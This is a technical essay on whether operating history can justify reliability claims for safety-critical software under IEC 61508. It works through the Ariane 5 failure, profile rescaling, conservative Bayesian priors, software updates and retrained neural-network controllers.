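The company that makes the sensor's peripheral chips then replaces its 8-bit model with a backward-compatible 16-bit one, and the supplier has to switch. The supplier studies the chip maker's proofs and tests and concludes that the new chips and their drivers will handle every old instruction exactly as before, to a reliability of one failure in 100 million hours. Ladkin calls the grounds for this conclusion impeccable. The supplier does not change the main software.

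The existing plants normally run at about 100°C and 95% humidity, with nothing corrosive in the air. When something goes wrong, conditions can reach 500°C and 100% humidity, with some caustics, for a few hours. The operators then shut the plant down, inspect the sensor and start up again. A new customer's plant reaches the same extremes for a few hours every day, as part of normal operation. The sensor's specification allows for this, so an assessor decides the two uses are sufficiently similar.

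The new chips are more sensitive to their surroundings than the old ones and report errors more often. The software can handle errors, but it has never had to handle four at once. It has enough space to log four simultaneous errors twice. The third time, a buffer overflows and the software crashes. This never happened a third time at the older plants, because the shutdown after each upset restarted the software. At the new plant, the sensor fails dangerously about once every two weeks, which is about 300 times as often as SIL 1 allows.

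Ladkin blames the 2010 conditions for letting this through. He is a little unfair to IEC, because the summary that Omron reprints also calls for analysis and testing if the old and new uses differ in any way, and a few hours a day at 500°C is a difference. But an assessor who believes that the specification already covers those hours has no reason to ask for more tests. The evidence about the chips was also good, but it covered only what they do with each instruction, and the trouble came from how often they report errors.

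A statistician would have rejected the claim on two grounds. Extreme inputs are far more frequent at the new plant than in the record. And the record may be incomplete, because the part that failed was the logger, which might not log its own failure. The number of hours was not a problem. SIL 1 takes 300,000 failure-free hours at 95% confidence and 460,000 at 99%, and the supplier had more than either. (Ladkin's paper labels the two figures 90% and 95%, which makes the supplier's evidence look weaker than it was. His later paper with Littlewood has the correct labels.)

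### What the repaired sensor can claim

The supplier fixes the buffer and releases version 1.5. Ladkin does not count the earlier operating hours as evidence for the new version. He says version 1.4 was "disproven in use" and that nobody knows how many similar faults remain.

The supplier separates the code that processes temperature readings from the logger. It shows assessors the formal verification of the temperature code, rewrites the logger, and analyses how the two interact. It then sells 100 of the repaired sensors to plants with similarly harsh conditions. Within a year, the sensors run there for a combined half a million hours without failure, which is enough for SIL 1.

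The next customer has a similar plant but needs SIL 2, which requires 3 million operating hours. With 100 sensors in service, the remaining 2.5 million hours will take almost three years to accumulate. The customer goes to a competitor that logs much less but followed the prescribed development methods, and an assessor passes the competitor's sensor. Ladkin notes that the assessor is not wrong under IEC 61508. Another customer then asks for the repaired sensor at SIL 2 anyway, because no other supplier analyses its software so thoroughly.

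Ladkin doesn't say how the supplier should answer. The customer's reasoning has some merit. Half a million hours without a failure give only 39% confidence that the failure rate is below the upper limit for SIL 2, but the competitor has no such figure to offer.

He sketches a possible way to avoid the wait. The supplier could use Littlewood's model of random transitions between states, estimate the probability of each transition from the logs, and calculate how often a dangerous failure should occur. He asks whether this would work, and on its own it probably wouldn't, because sorting the same hours into states adds no hours. A failure that never appears in half a million hours of logs could still occur up to six times per million hours, at 95% confidence, unless knowledge of the program's design rules it out.

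### When one input is different

Ladkin and Littlewood use a smaller difference to explain why similar operating profiles are not enough. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that gives technicians access to its internal data. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on, and the software then rarely produces the output that the safety function needs. Its developers know the combination, but an engineer who reuses the software may not. The operating history usually leaves out maintenance sessions because they seem irrelevant to normal use. If the new plant occasionally produces the combination, the safety function will occasionally fail, even though the old and new profiles agree on every other input. An insider who knew the combination could disable the function almost continuously.

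The engineer can at least ask the developers about a maintenance mode, but nobody knew that the program depended on satellite signals until the assessors discovered it with a jammer. The program did not need its location, so an engineer comparing two sites for it would have been unlikely to compare their satellite reception.

These examples show that one different input can ruin a prediction, but most differences are less harmful. Suppose a function starts afresh on each demand, and one demand in 1,000 at the new plant is of a kind that the old plant never produced. If the other demands come in the same proportions as before, the PFD can rise by at most 0.001, even if the software fails every time on the new kind. That hardly matters for a SIL 1 function, but it is ten times the entire limit for SIL 4. (The maintenance mode could do more damage than this if the software stays in it and misses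 later demands as well.)

Strict identity is also impossible for the many control programs that read a clock, because the time is never the same twice. Ladkin (2015), in *Statistical Assessment of SW*, proposes that the engineer prove that the software's behaviour depends only on the intervals between events, and thinks this is possible in many cases. But this proof involves arguing that a particular difference between past and future does not matter, so even the strict test leaves room for judgement.

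Schäbe and Braband allow more change in the operating context than Ladkin does. For them, it is enough that the assumptions "hold approximately and are plausible". The environment in which the history was recorded must be typical for that kind of component, including the changes that normally occur in it, and the new environment must be similar. Their test is closer to the wording of IEC 61508, and it is probably the only version that a plant owner could pass. But neither they nor Ladkin would have accepted the operating history of the software that destroyed the first Ariane 5 as evidence.

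### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5, the successor to Ariane 4, veered off course, broke up and exploded on its maiden flight on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the cause to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The system's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

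Part of that software aligned the instruments before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had requested this more than ten years before, so that crews could quickly restart the countdown on earlier Ariane models after a late hold. Crews had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it. The board presumes that the project kept it because changing software that worked well on Ariane 4 seemed unwise.

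The alignment code calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On an Ariane 4 flight, the value stayed safely below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value exceeded it. The software then shut down its processor, as its specification required for any such error. That response was designed on the assumption that errors came from random hardware failures, which a backup unit could handle. But the backup ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

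The developers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but protected only four to limit the processor's workload. They believed that physical limits or large safety margins would keep the other three within range, which was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4.

More flights of Ariane 4 would not have exposed the fault, because its trajectory could not produce a value high enough to trigger it, so no number of successful flights would have been evidence about Ariane 5. Schäbe and Braband count 116 missions in which the component worked, including some after 1996, and remark that this is far too few for any reasonable SIL claim. At 95% confidence, 116 successes show only that the component fails on fewer than about 2.5% of missions.

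In the mailing-list discussion of proven in use, Leveson argued that the Ariane 5 accident disproves the assumption that hours of successful operation can justify confidence in a program's safety. Ladkin replied that the accident disproves nothing about the statistical method, because the software's reuse violated one of the method's main conditions. He is right about the method, but the project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the system's specification, which suggests how easily capable engineers can overlook that condition.

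The board says that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals and a turntable would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units fully qualified. The board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the units.

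### Rescaling the record to a new profile

An engineer who knows how the new use differs from the old may be able to recalculate what the history supports, instead of accepting it unchanged or discarding it.

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, does this by measuring how often each segment of a program runs. He starts from the worst-case failure rate that he and Bloomfield had derived, N / (et) for a program with N faults after t hours of use, and multiplies it by a scale factor:

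S = Σ (Lⱼ / L) × (q′ⱼ / qⱼ)

Here Lⱼ / L is segment j's share of the program's lines, and qⱼ and q′ⱼ are how often the segment runs in the old and new uses. A segment that will run 50 times as often as before counts 50 times as much.

In Bishop's simplest example, a program has three segments of ten lines each. The first always runs, and then the program branches to one of the other two. If it took one branch 99% of the time in the past and will take each branch half the time in future, the worst-case failure rate rises 17-fold. If it took both branches equally often in the past, the worst-case rate stays the same whatever the future split.

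Bishop also tried the method on a reactor-trip program with 12 known faults. Mid-range inputs seldom reached the code for extreme values, so switching from mid-range to mostly extreme inputs raised the bound 346-fold. When the past inputs instead covered the range evenly, switching to either of the other two profiles raised it by no more than 21%. He told the mailing list that experience from several different profiles comes closer to even coverage, which supports Squair's view that varied use is more likely to expose faults.

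The method's weak point is its assumption that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its segment runs, whatever values the segment processes. Bishop himself calls this assumption open to challenge, and Ariane 5 violated it. The conversion that failed was part of the same routine on both rockets, but the number was larger on Ariane 5. A count of how often the code ran would have given little warning. The method would have worked better for the temperature sensor, because the error-handling code ran much more often at the harsh plant.

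*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) sorts past use by type of condition, so its method needs neither access to the code nor an estimate of the number of faults. Suppose the record contains tᵢ failure-free hours in condition i, and the software fails at a rate of λᵢ in that condition. The probability of seeing no failures is then e^(−Σλᵢtᵢ). For 95% confidence, the engineer considers every combination of rates for which this probability is at least 5%, so Σλᵢtᵢ can be at most 3.0.

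If the new plant will spend a share pᵢ of its time in condition i, its failure rate will be Σpᵢλᵢ. The worst case assigns the whole allowance of 3.0 to the condition with the most future use relative to past evidence. The failure rate at the new plant is therefore at most:

λ = 3.0 × the largest value of pᵢ / tᵢ

If the conditions occur in the same proportions as before, this is the usual formula for failure-free hours.

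### Three million hours, nearly all of them calm

Suppose a manufacturer has 3 million failure-free hours, enough for SIL 2 at 95% confidence. Its controllers spent 0.1% of that time, or 3,000 hours, in upset conditions, with the process outside its normal range. The failure rate during upsets could therefore be as high as 3.0 / 3,000, or 10⁻³ per hour. At a new plant that is in upset 10% of the time, the bound on the overall failure rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the upper limit for SIL 1.

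| Time in upset at the new plant | Failure rate per hour below, at 95% confidence | Highest SIL supported | Upset hours needed for SIL 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 30,000 |
| 10% | 10⁻⁴ | None | 300,000 |

The software may work well during upsets, but the record contains too little evidence to show it, and more hours of calm operation would not help. To support SIL 1 at the plant with 10% upsets, the manufacturer needs another 27,000 failure-free hours in upset conditions, which ten test rigs could run in about 16 weeks.

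The same reasoning applies to demands. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 successful tests, only six of which were of the rarest type. If future demands come in the same proportions, the PFD is below 0.001 at 95% confidence. If the rarest type rises from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, their formula gives a bound of 0.051, and an exact calculation gives 0.040. Adding 300 tests of that type would reduce the worst case to about 0.002. They also check an earlier formula by Ehrenberger, which gives 0.002 without any extra tests, about a twentieth of the exact figure, so an engineer who used it would be far too confident.

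According to REF 2021, a British assessment of university research, the chair of an IEC 61508 sub-group has contacted Bishop about updating the guidance in this area.

The method still depends on how the engineer divides up the conditions, because past and future inputs must come from the same distribution within each type. Suppose the temperature sensor's half-million hours included 500 in upset, and the harsh plant was in upset for three hours a day. The formula would then allow for a failure about every eight weeks, which would have been enough to stop the SIL 1 claim. The sensor actually failed every two weeks. Upsets at the old plants always ended with a restart, but those at the harsh plant didn't, so the upset hours were not equivalent.

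An engineer who treated high horizontal velocity as a separate condition for Ariane 5 would have found no operating experience of it, and therefore no evidence that the software could handle it. However, this check would have required someone to recognize first that velocity mattered.

### What an assessor can check

IEC's 2016 specification deals with part of the problem. According to a catalogue summary, the hardware, compiler settings, configuration and interfaces should closely match those of the previous use, and the applicant has to analyse and document any deviation. The documentation should also cover the combinations of input and output data and the program's timing.

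In a mailing-list thread on *Modelling and coding guidelines*, Ladkin asks an engineer a harder question, which is whether anyone can guarantee that only the logged inputs will occur in future, and just as often. Few owners could give that guarantee, but an assessor can still look for the differences that did the damage in the earlier examples:

- **Ranges:** Compare the lowest and highest value of each variable in the record with those expected at the new site. After Ariane 5, the inquiry board recommended identifying every assumption in the code about such values, and including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements.
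- **Time in each condition:** Ask for separate totals of hours or demands in normal operation, in upsets and during start-up. A single grand total can hide a condition that hardly ever occurred.
- **Restarts:** Find out how long the software ran between restarts, and whether the new plant will run it for longer.
- **Hidden modes:** Ask the developers which inputs can change the software's mode, including those they consider relevant only to maintenance.
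- **Supposedly irrelevant inputs:** Disturb them deliberately, as the assessors did with the jammer.

The assessor can also ask for a test of the old software on data from the new plant, or on simulated data if the plant does not exist yet. Once the plant is running, Bishop recommends monitoring how often each part of the program runs and adjusting the bound if the profile has changed. Logging the hours spent in each condition would serve the same purpose for Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, and would be easier for most plants.

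For the plant owner, restarts may be the biggest gap in the record. If the old plant restarted the controller once a year, the history contains nine restarts. At 95% confidence, nine successful restarts show only that the controller fails on fewer than 28% of restarts. At a site with ten power cuts a year, that would allow nearly three failures a year. The owner could lower this limit by cutting the controller's power 300 times on a test bench, at varied moments and with varied pressure signals. At five minutes per restart, this would take 25 hours, and if every restart succeeded, the limit would fall to 1%.

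## Whether a software change voids the history

Suppose the plant owner's controller has the 497-day counter overflow that a restart every summer would have hidden, and the new site will run for two years between shutdowns. The manufacturer offers an update that fixes the overflow by changing a few lines of code. The owner can install the old version, which has nine years of history and a known fault, or the new one, which has never run at a plant.

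### Old hours and new versions

On the strict view, a new version is a new program, and its count of failure-free hours starts at zero. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on judging software by running it, states the rule as "no updated versions!" Software has many branch points where a tiny difference sends it down another path, so an engineer can't relax the conditions slightly and accept slightly less confidence. For example, a programmer is said to have disabled Linux's random-number generator by clearing some leftover memory, which the programmer probably considered a small change.

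The strict view would give a manufacturer who wants the credit a reason to leave known faults unfixed. A fleet of 100 controllers accumulates 219,000 hours in three months. If the manufacturer releases a new version every quarter and the count restarts each time, the fleet will never reach the 300,000 failure-free hours needed for SIL 1 at 95% confidence.

On the practical view, software keeps most of the credit for its operating history after a small change if a sound impact analysis supports it. Engineers trace which parts of the program and which safety functions the change could affect. If the overflow fix touches only the counter and the code that reads it, nine years of evidence about the rest of the program still seems relevant. Some regulators reason similarly. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to the old one, and the US Food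 and Drug Administration simplifies approval for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

Annex D of IEC 61508 lets engineers combine operating hours only from identical versions of the software. The 2016 specification is slightly more lenient about documented deviations, but even recompiling the same code with different settings counts as a deviation. When safety-related software is modified, Part 3 of the standard requires an impact analysis and a return to the appropriate stage of development. These requirements cover how to make the change safely but don't specify how many of the earlier hours still count.

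*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) finds that neither IEC 61508 nor ISO 26262 specifies how much weight to give a belief that a change did no harm. According to the paper, assessors often accept either all the old evidence or none of it. The 61508 Association's guide does call for a quantitative justification before an applicant counts several versions as one.

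Impact analysis works best on evidence that comes in separate pieces. A test of one module remains valid if nothing the module depends on has changed. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes a tool that uses annotations in the safety argument, such as version information, to flag evidence that a change may have invalidated. The tool works like build tools that recompile only out-of-date files.

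Operating hours are harder to separate by component, because each hour is evidence about the whole program. In *Bayesian Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems*, Popov divides an upgraded system into partial views instead of assessing all its components together. A full assessment would require specifying how the components' failure probabilities depend on one another, and many of those dependencies are counterintuitive.

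### Starting from a chance that there is no fault

The formula for failure-free hours uses only the operating record. An assessor may also have reasons to believe that the software contains no dangerous fault, and *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) shows how to combine this belief with the record. Fault-free software never fails, so if the chance of fault-freeness is 90%, the software has at least a 90% chance of running for any period without failure, even before it has an operating record.

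A failure-free record improves on that. Let P be the chance of fault-freeness before operation, which statisticians call a prior probability. If the software does have a fault, let s be its chance of surviving T hours. The chance of surviving the first T hours is then P + (1 − P)s, and the chance of surviving 2T hours is P + (1 − P)s². Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that software which has survived T hours will survive another T:

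R = (P + (1 − P)s²) / (P + (1 − P)s)

Nobody knows s, so the assessor looks for the value that makes R smallest. If s is close to 1, the fault is so rare that it will probably stay hidden for another T hours. If s is close to 0, faulty software would almost certainly have failed already, so software that has survived is probably fault-free. The worst case lies in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives s = √P / (1 + √P), and the smallest R is twice that:

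R = 2√P / (1 + √P)

For P = 0.9, R is 97.4%, so a plant owner who could justify that prior could claim at least that chance of another nine failure-free years in the same use. The worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in 12 years, which is rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to matter in the next nine years. Strigini and Povyakalo also prove that spreading the belief over many failure rates can't give a lower result than this single worst rate.

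With no prior evidence, nine years without failure gave only an even chance of another nine. That figure came from treating all failure rates as equally plausible, whereas 97.4% is a worst case, which would fall to zero if P were zero.

This approach is called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the mathematics finds the least favourable set of detailed beliefs that agrees with them. The usual alternative is to assume that if the software is faulty, every PFD from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After 1,000 successful demands, the two give very different chances of another 1,000:

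| Chance of fault-freeness beforehand | Chance of another 1,000 successes, worst case | The same, if every PFD is equally plausible for faulty software |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.4% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 99.95% |
| 10% | 48.1% | 99.6% |

Under the assumption in the last column, faulty software is expected to fail on half its demands. Software that bad would fail almost at once, so a few successes are enough to make the assessor far too confident. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore call the assumption's apparent caution deceptive.

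The result can easily depend almost entirely on the prior. For the valve on the pressure vessel, a 90% prior chance of no faults and six successful demands would bring the average PFD below the required 1 in 150, even in the worst case. If every PFD were considered equally plausible beforehand, that would take 148 successful demands, and claiming a PFD below 1 in 150 with 95% confidence would take 450. But if the assessor should have said 50% instead of 90%, the average PFD after six demands could be as high as 0.042, about six times the limit.

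### Who could justify the prior

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to argue that a product is free of faults. A company might show that the same process produced a series of similar products that proved fault-free. Or it might know from experience what share of faults its checks catch, and estimate how many there were to begin with. Neither argument is conclusive, because nobody can be certain that even an old product has no faults left. They therefore propose claiming that the PFD is extremely close to zero, which gives almost the same predictions for a limited period as claiming that it is zero. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* (2018) develops the first argument, using the failure-free operation of earlier systems built by the same process.

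Expert opinion is a poor substitute for such data because an assessor of critical software sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people known to judge probabilities well, such as weather forecasters and bookmakers, learn quickly whether they were right. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly a thorough assessment can go wrong.

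Compliance with a standard might support a prior, but Ladkin's objection that nobody has shown that the prescribed methods cause software to be good applies here too. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) proposes an experimental test of the theory that compliance justifies confidence in fault-freeness, which in turn justifies a prediction of failure-free operation. Counting faults or failures in finished products would not be an adequate test, because there should be hardly any to count.

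Companies that collect good data on their own products are most likely to have the evidence. The plant owner has limited development records and no access to the manufacturer's fault statistics, so a figure of 90% would be little more than a guess.

A single failure also rules out the claim, because software that has failed is not fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo say that fixing the fault creates a new product, which needs a new prior. This is close to the strict view and to Ladkin's treatment of the repaired temperature sensor. Like a failure, the known overflow prevents the plant owner from claiming that the old version is fault-free at a site that runs for two years at a stretch.

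### Replacing software with something thought to be better

The simplest way to extend a prediction to a changed version of the software is to add the probability that the change did harm to the old version's probability of failure. Suppose the old version has a 2.6% chance of failing in the next nine years, and the engineers are 95% sure that the change did no harm. The new version's chance of failing in that period is then at most 2.6% + 5%, or 7.6%. Even a change of a few lines can add nearly twice as much to this total as the whole of the old program. To keep the total at 5% or less, the engineers would have to be at least 97.6% sure that the change did no harm.

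Failure-free operation of the new version reduces the doubt. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates by how much when a new system takes over the same job in the same environment, such as a replacement protection system at a nuclear plant. For this calculation, the assessor states how confident they are that the new system's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is no higher than the old one's.

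In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below 0.001 and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. Before any tests, the new system's average PFD could be as high as 0.11, because the stated beliefs don't exclude a new system that fails every time. This upper limit falls to 0.005 after ten tests without a failure and to 0.00104 after 1,000, but no number of tests can bring it below 0.001, because the assessor has expressed no confidence in a lower figure for either system.

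A stronger belief about the old system removes this floor. If the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of being fault-free, the new system's average PFD falls to 0.00036 after 1,000 successes and to 0.000037 after 10,000.

Littlewood and colleagues also consider an old system whose record is good enough for an assessor to give a full probability distribution for its PFD, with a mean of about 0.001. After 100,000 successful demands on the new system, the worst-case mean PFD is 0.00004 if the assessor is 99% sure that the new system is no worse than the old one, but 0.00014 if they are only 90% sure. At 90%, no number of successful demands can bring the worst-case mean below 0.0001. At 50%, the limit would be about 0.0007, so tests could show only that the new system is roughly as good as the old one.

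Using the old system's record can increase the amount of testing required. In a similar example with 90% confidence, the method needs 100,000 successful demands to reach an average PFD of 0.000114. The standard formula, which ignores the old system, needs about 40,000 to show the same PFD with 99% confidence. An assessor with only moderate confidence in a change may do better to leave out the old record and test the new system alone.

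Littlewood and colleagues show that applying the assessor's beliefs about the old system's PFD unchanged to the new one is too optimistic once tests begin, even if the new system is certainly no worse. In their example, this shortcut gives an average PFD of 0.000009 after 100,000 successful tests, while the true worst case is 0.000026, about three times as high. The shortcut gives too little weight to the possibility that the old system was bad and the new one is somewhat better but still not good. Tests quickly rule out a new system as bad as the old one, but take much longer to rule out one that is somewhat better.

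Littlewood and colleagues know of no case where anyone has quantified their confidence that a new system is no worse than the old one. For a bug fix, they suggest 50% as a cautious figure, since programmers are more likely to improve a program than to harm it. An added safety check or a formal comparison of the two programs could justify higher confidence. Replacing a component with a better one could justify less confidence than it seems to, because the new component may meet its specification perfectly and still make the system worse if the specification is wrong.

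The overflow fix could justify high confidence that the earlier version's history still applies. The manufacturer could compare the compiled code of the two versions, show that every path that doesn't use the counter is unchanged, and test the counter by starting it just below its limit. These checks would take days rather than years. A major release that restructures the program can't be compared this way, so its predecessor's operating hours should count for little.

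### Introducing a new version gradually

The manufacturer could first install the update in a few controllers, and let good results there justify installing it in more. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast such an expansion can go. Their main example is self-driving vehicles, but they say the argument applies to the early use of any system. They extend the calculation with a prior chance of fault-freeness to future periods longer or shorter than the past one:

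| Future operation, as a multiple of past failure-free operation | Prior needed for 90% confidence of no failure | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

With a prior of 92%, a year of operation without a failure supports 95% confidence in another five failure-free years at the same rate of use. If the prior should have been 84%, the risk of a failure over those five years could be 10% instead of 5%. Confidence in failure-free operation for 100 times as long as the record is hardly higher than the prior.

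A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, and the five years shrink to √6 − 1, or about 1.45 years. In one simulated case, five vehicles run for two years before production starts at ten a month. The period covered by 95% confidence drops to ten months, then grows again as experience accumulates. Producing only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months.

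Bishop and colleagues think a high prior is plausible for a very simple safety monitor in a controlled setting such as a mine or a factory, but not for vehicles on public roads. For more complex systems, an assessor can claim instead that the PFD is probably below some small value, but the predicted PFD can then never fall below that value. An assessor who starts with 0.001 will still predict 0.001 after a billion successful demands.

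The calculation assumes that the software stays the same. Bishop and colleagues say that if upgrades are frequent, it applies only to the short periods between them, unless the developer can convincingly show that the changes don't reduce safety. A gradual introduction limits how many sites a bad update can affect, but it doesn't let the old version's operating hours count toward the new one. The first few sites bear most of the risk if the prior was too high.

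### Recent work on combining old and new evidence

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, combine operating experience from before the change, a prior probability that the software has no faults, and confidence that the change did no harm. They find that the old record can contribute substantially to predicting the new version's reliability, especially while that version has little operating experience of its own. The benefit has limits and depends on the strength of the analysis behind the change.

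Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2026) calculate how much evidence from before a change counts after it. In their example, a self-driving vehicle stays the same while the season changes from winter to summer. The assessor is 80% sure, for each season, that the vehicle fails in at most one traffic scenario in 10,000, and 90% sure that it is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. The aim is to show that it fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. They find that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 in summer. They leave software updates to future work, although Littlewood and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same whether the program or its environment changes.

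Their example may be too generous. After 1,000 winter scenarios and 200 summer ones, they report a worst-case confidence of about 90%. But an assessor could share all the stated beliefs and divide the possibilities as follows:

- a 70% chance that the vehicle fails once in 10,000 scenarios in both seasons
- a 10% chance that it just misses the target in both
- a 10% chance that it never fails in winter but just misses the target in summer
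- a 10% chance that it always fails in winter but fails only once in 10,000 scenarios in summer.

The same evidence then gives only 85%. Either the calculation includes a further restriction or the reported worst case is not the worst.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive further worst-case predictions of failure-free operation. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They warn that even a conservative calculation can give dangerously optimistic results if the log records only that a failure occurred, without its type.

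Salako and Muhammad also examine what happens if the assessor doubts that successive results are independent. With any such doubt, confidence rises at first with each success but eventually peaks and falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes may just mean that conditions stayed easy. They limit their results to the periods between significant software updates, which include further training of a learned classifier.

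### Leaving one channel unchanged

A designer can also arrange the system so that most updates matter less. The chapter that forbids updated versions describes a method by Littlewood and Rushby for a system with two channels. The first is as complex as the job requires and only has to be reasonably reliable. The second is simple enough to be plausibly fault-free, and it brings the system to a safe state if the first fails dangerously.

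The system fails only if a common cause defeats both channels, or if the complex channel fails and the simple one has a fault. In the chapter's example, the complex channel has a PFD of 10⁻³, the simple one has a 10⁻³ chance of containing a fault, and the chance of a common cause is 10⁻⁵. The system's PFD is then about 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

If an update made the complex channel ten times less reliable, the system's PFD would rise only to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Overconfidence about the simple channel would have a larger effect. If that channel's chance of containing a fault were really one in ten, the PFD would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the original figure. The method also assumes that every failure in the complex channel is detected and that an update introduces no common cause of failure, for example by changing how the two channels communicate.

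For the pressure vessel, the simple channel could be a small separate unit that reads its own pressure sensor and opens the valve at 2.6 bar. The manufacturer could then update the main controller as often as needed, while the small unit ran the same few lines of code for decades.

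## The case that a retrained controller starts again from zero

Suppose the manufacturer now sells a learned main controller for the vessel, to run beside the small pressure unit. It is a neural network that reads pressures, temperatures and flows ten times a second and sets the feed valve. Its behaviour comes from thousands of parameters fitted to plant data. The risk assessment relies on it to keep the pressure in range at all times, so it has a limit on failures per hour.

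Whether its operating hours can count as evidence depends mainly on when the parameters change:

- **Frozen after training:** the parameters never change in service.
- **Retrained in releases:** from time to time the manufacturer trains the network again and sends every site the same new parameters.
- **Learning continuously:** each controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs the plant.

| Condition for using the record | Frozen | Retrained in releases | Learning continuously |
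|---|---|---|---|
| One identical version | Met | Met only between releases | Not met |
| Constant odds of failure | Met while the plant stays the same | Met at best between releases | Not met |
| Known starting state | Met if the network clears its memory | Met between releases, if the network clears its memory | Not met, unless every restart restores the original parameters |
| Same mix of inputs in future | Depends on the plant | Doubtful, because the new parameters change how the plant runs | Doubtful for the same reason |
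| Every failure recognized | Hard without a full specification | Equally hard | Equally hard |

### What a frozen controller's record can support

A frozen network is fixed software. ISO and IEC note in TR 5469, their technical report on AI in safety functions, that many AI systems are deterministic once trained (reprinted in Bureau of Indian Standards, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024). The same readings and stored data then always produce the same valve command, so the urn model applies as it does to hand-written code. If 35 of these controllers run for a year without a dangerous failure, they have enough operating hours for SIL 1 at 95% confidence.

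Accuracy on a test set is a poor substitute for operating hours. At ten commands a second, the network issues 36,000 an hour, and if every wrong command were dangerous, SIL 1 would allow fewer than one wrong command in 3.6 billion. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) made a similar calculation for image classifiers. At ten images a second, they would have needed an accuracy of 99.999997% to meet even the most lenient aviation target, one failure in 1,000 hours. The best classifiers of the time got more than one image in a hundred wrong. The comparison is harsh, because a wrong valve command that lasts a tenth of a second seldom hurts anyone. Operating hours remove the need to guess how many wrong commands add up to a dangerous failure.

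But a failure enters the record only if someone recognizes it. An engineer can check hand-written software against its specification, but according to ISO and IEC, the choice of training data takes the specification's place for a trained network, so there is no individual requirement to compare a command with. If the feed valve closes three seconds late and the pressure peaks at 2.5 bar, nobody can say for certain whether the network failed. A rupture is easy to recognize, so the record would contain the worst failures and probably miss many others.

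The record can also go out of date while the parameters stay the same. ISO and IEC give the example of a replacement sensor whose different bias voltage shifts the readings away from those in the training data. They call this data drift, and in terms of the urn, it changes how often each ball comes up. In concept drift, the right answer changes. Their example is a network that judges how close an operator may safely stand to a machine. If someone speeds the machine up, the distance readings may stay the same, but some of the old answers are no longer safe, so some white balls in the urn turn black.

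Hand-written software has the same weakness. For a network, the usual remedy is to retrain it, and then it is no longer frozen.

### Why nobody can confine a retraining

For the counter overflow, the manufacturer could compare the code of the two versions. Retraining can give nearly every parameter a new value while leaving the code that multiplies and adds them unchanged. Comparing the two parameter files would show thousands of small differences, but not which plant conditions they affect. The controller uses many of the same parameters for most inputs, so a change made for one situation can alter the response to any other.

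Suppose the manufacturer adds recordings of a sensor that drifts in cold weather to the training data. The retrained network handles cold weather better, but it may now close the feed valve too slowly after a power cut. ISO and IEC describe the general problem. In conventional safety software, engineers usually design protections against different risks so that they don't interfere, and test each one separately. With a learned model, training data added to reduce one risk can affect the protection against others.

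In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), Morikawa, of the Japanese company Witz, and Matsubara, of Nagoya University, conclude that engineers can't do a fine-grained impact analysis of a retraining and must revalidate the whole system after each one. Their paper is an early statement of what this means for proven in use. They accept proven in use for learned components because so many safety standards already contain it. But they read its conditions as requiring the program and processor to stay exactly the same throughout a long operating record, which under IEC 61508 means a year or more. They warn that this can prevent learned components from improving quickly through retraining.

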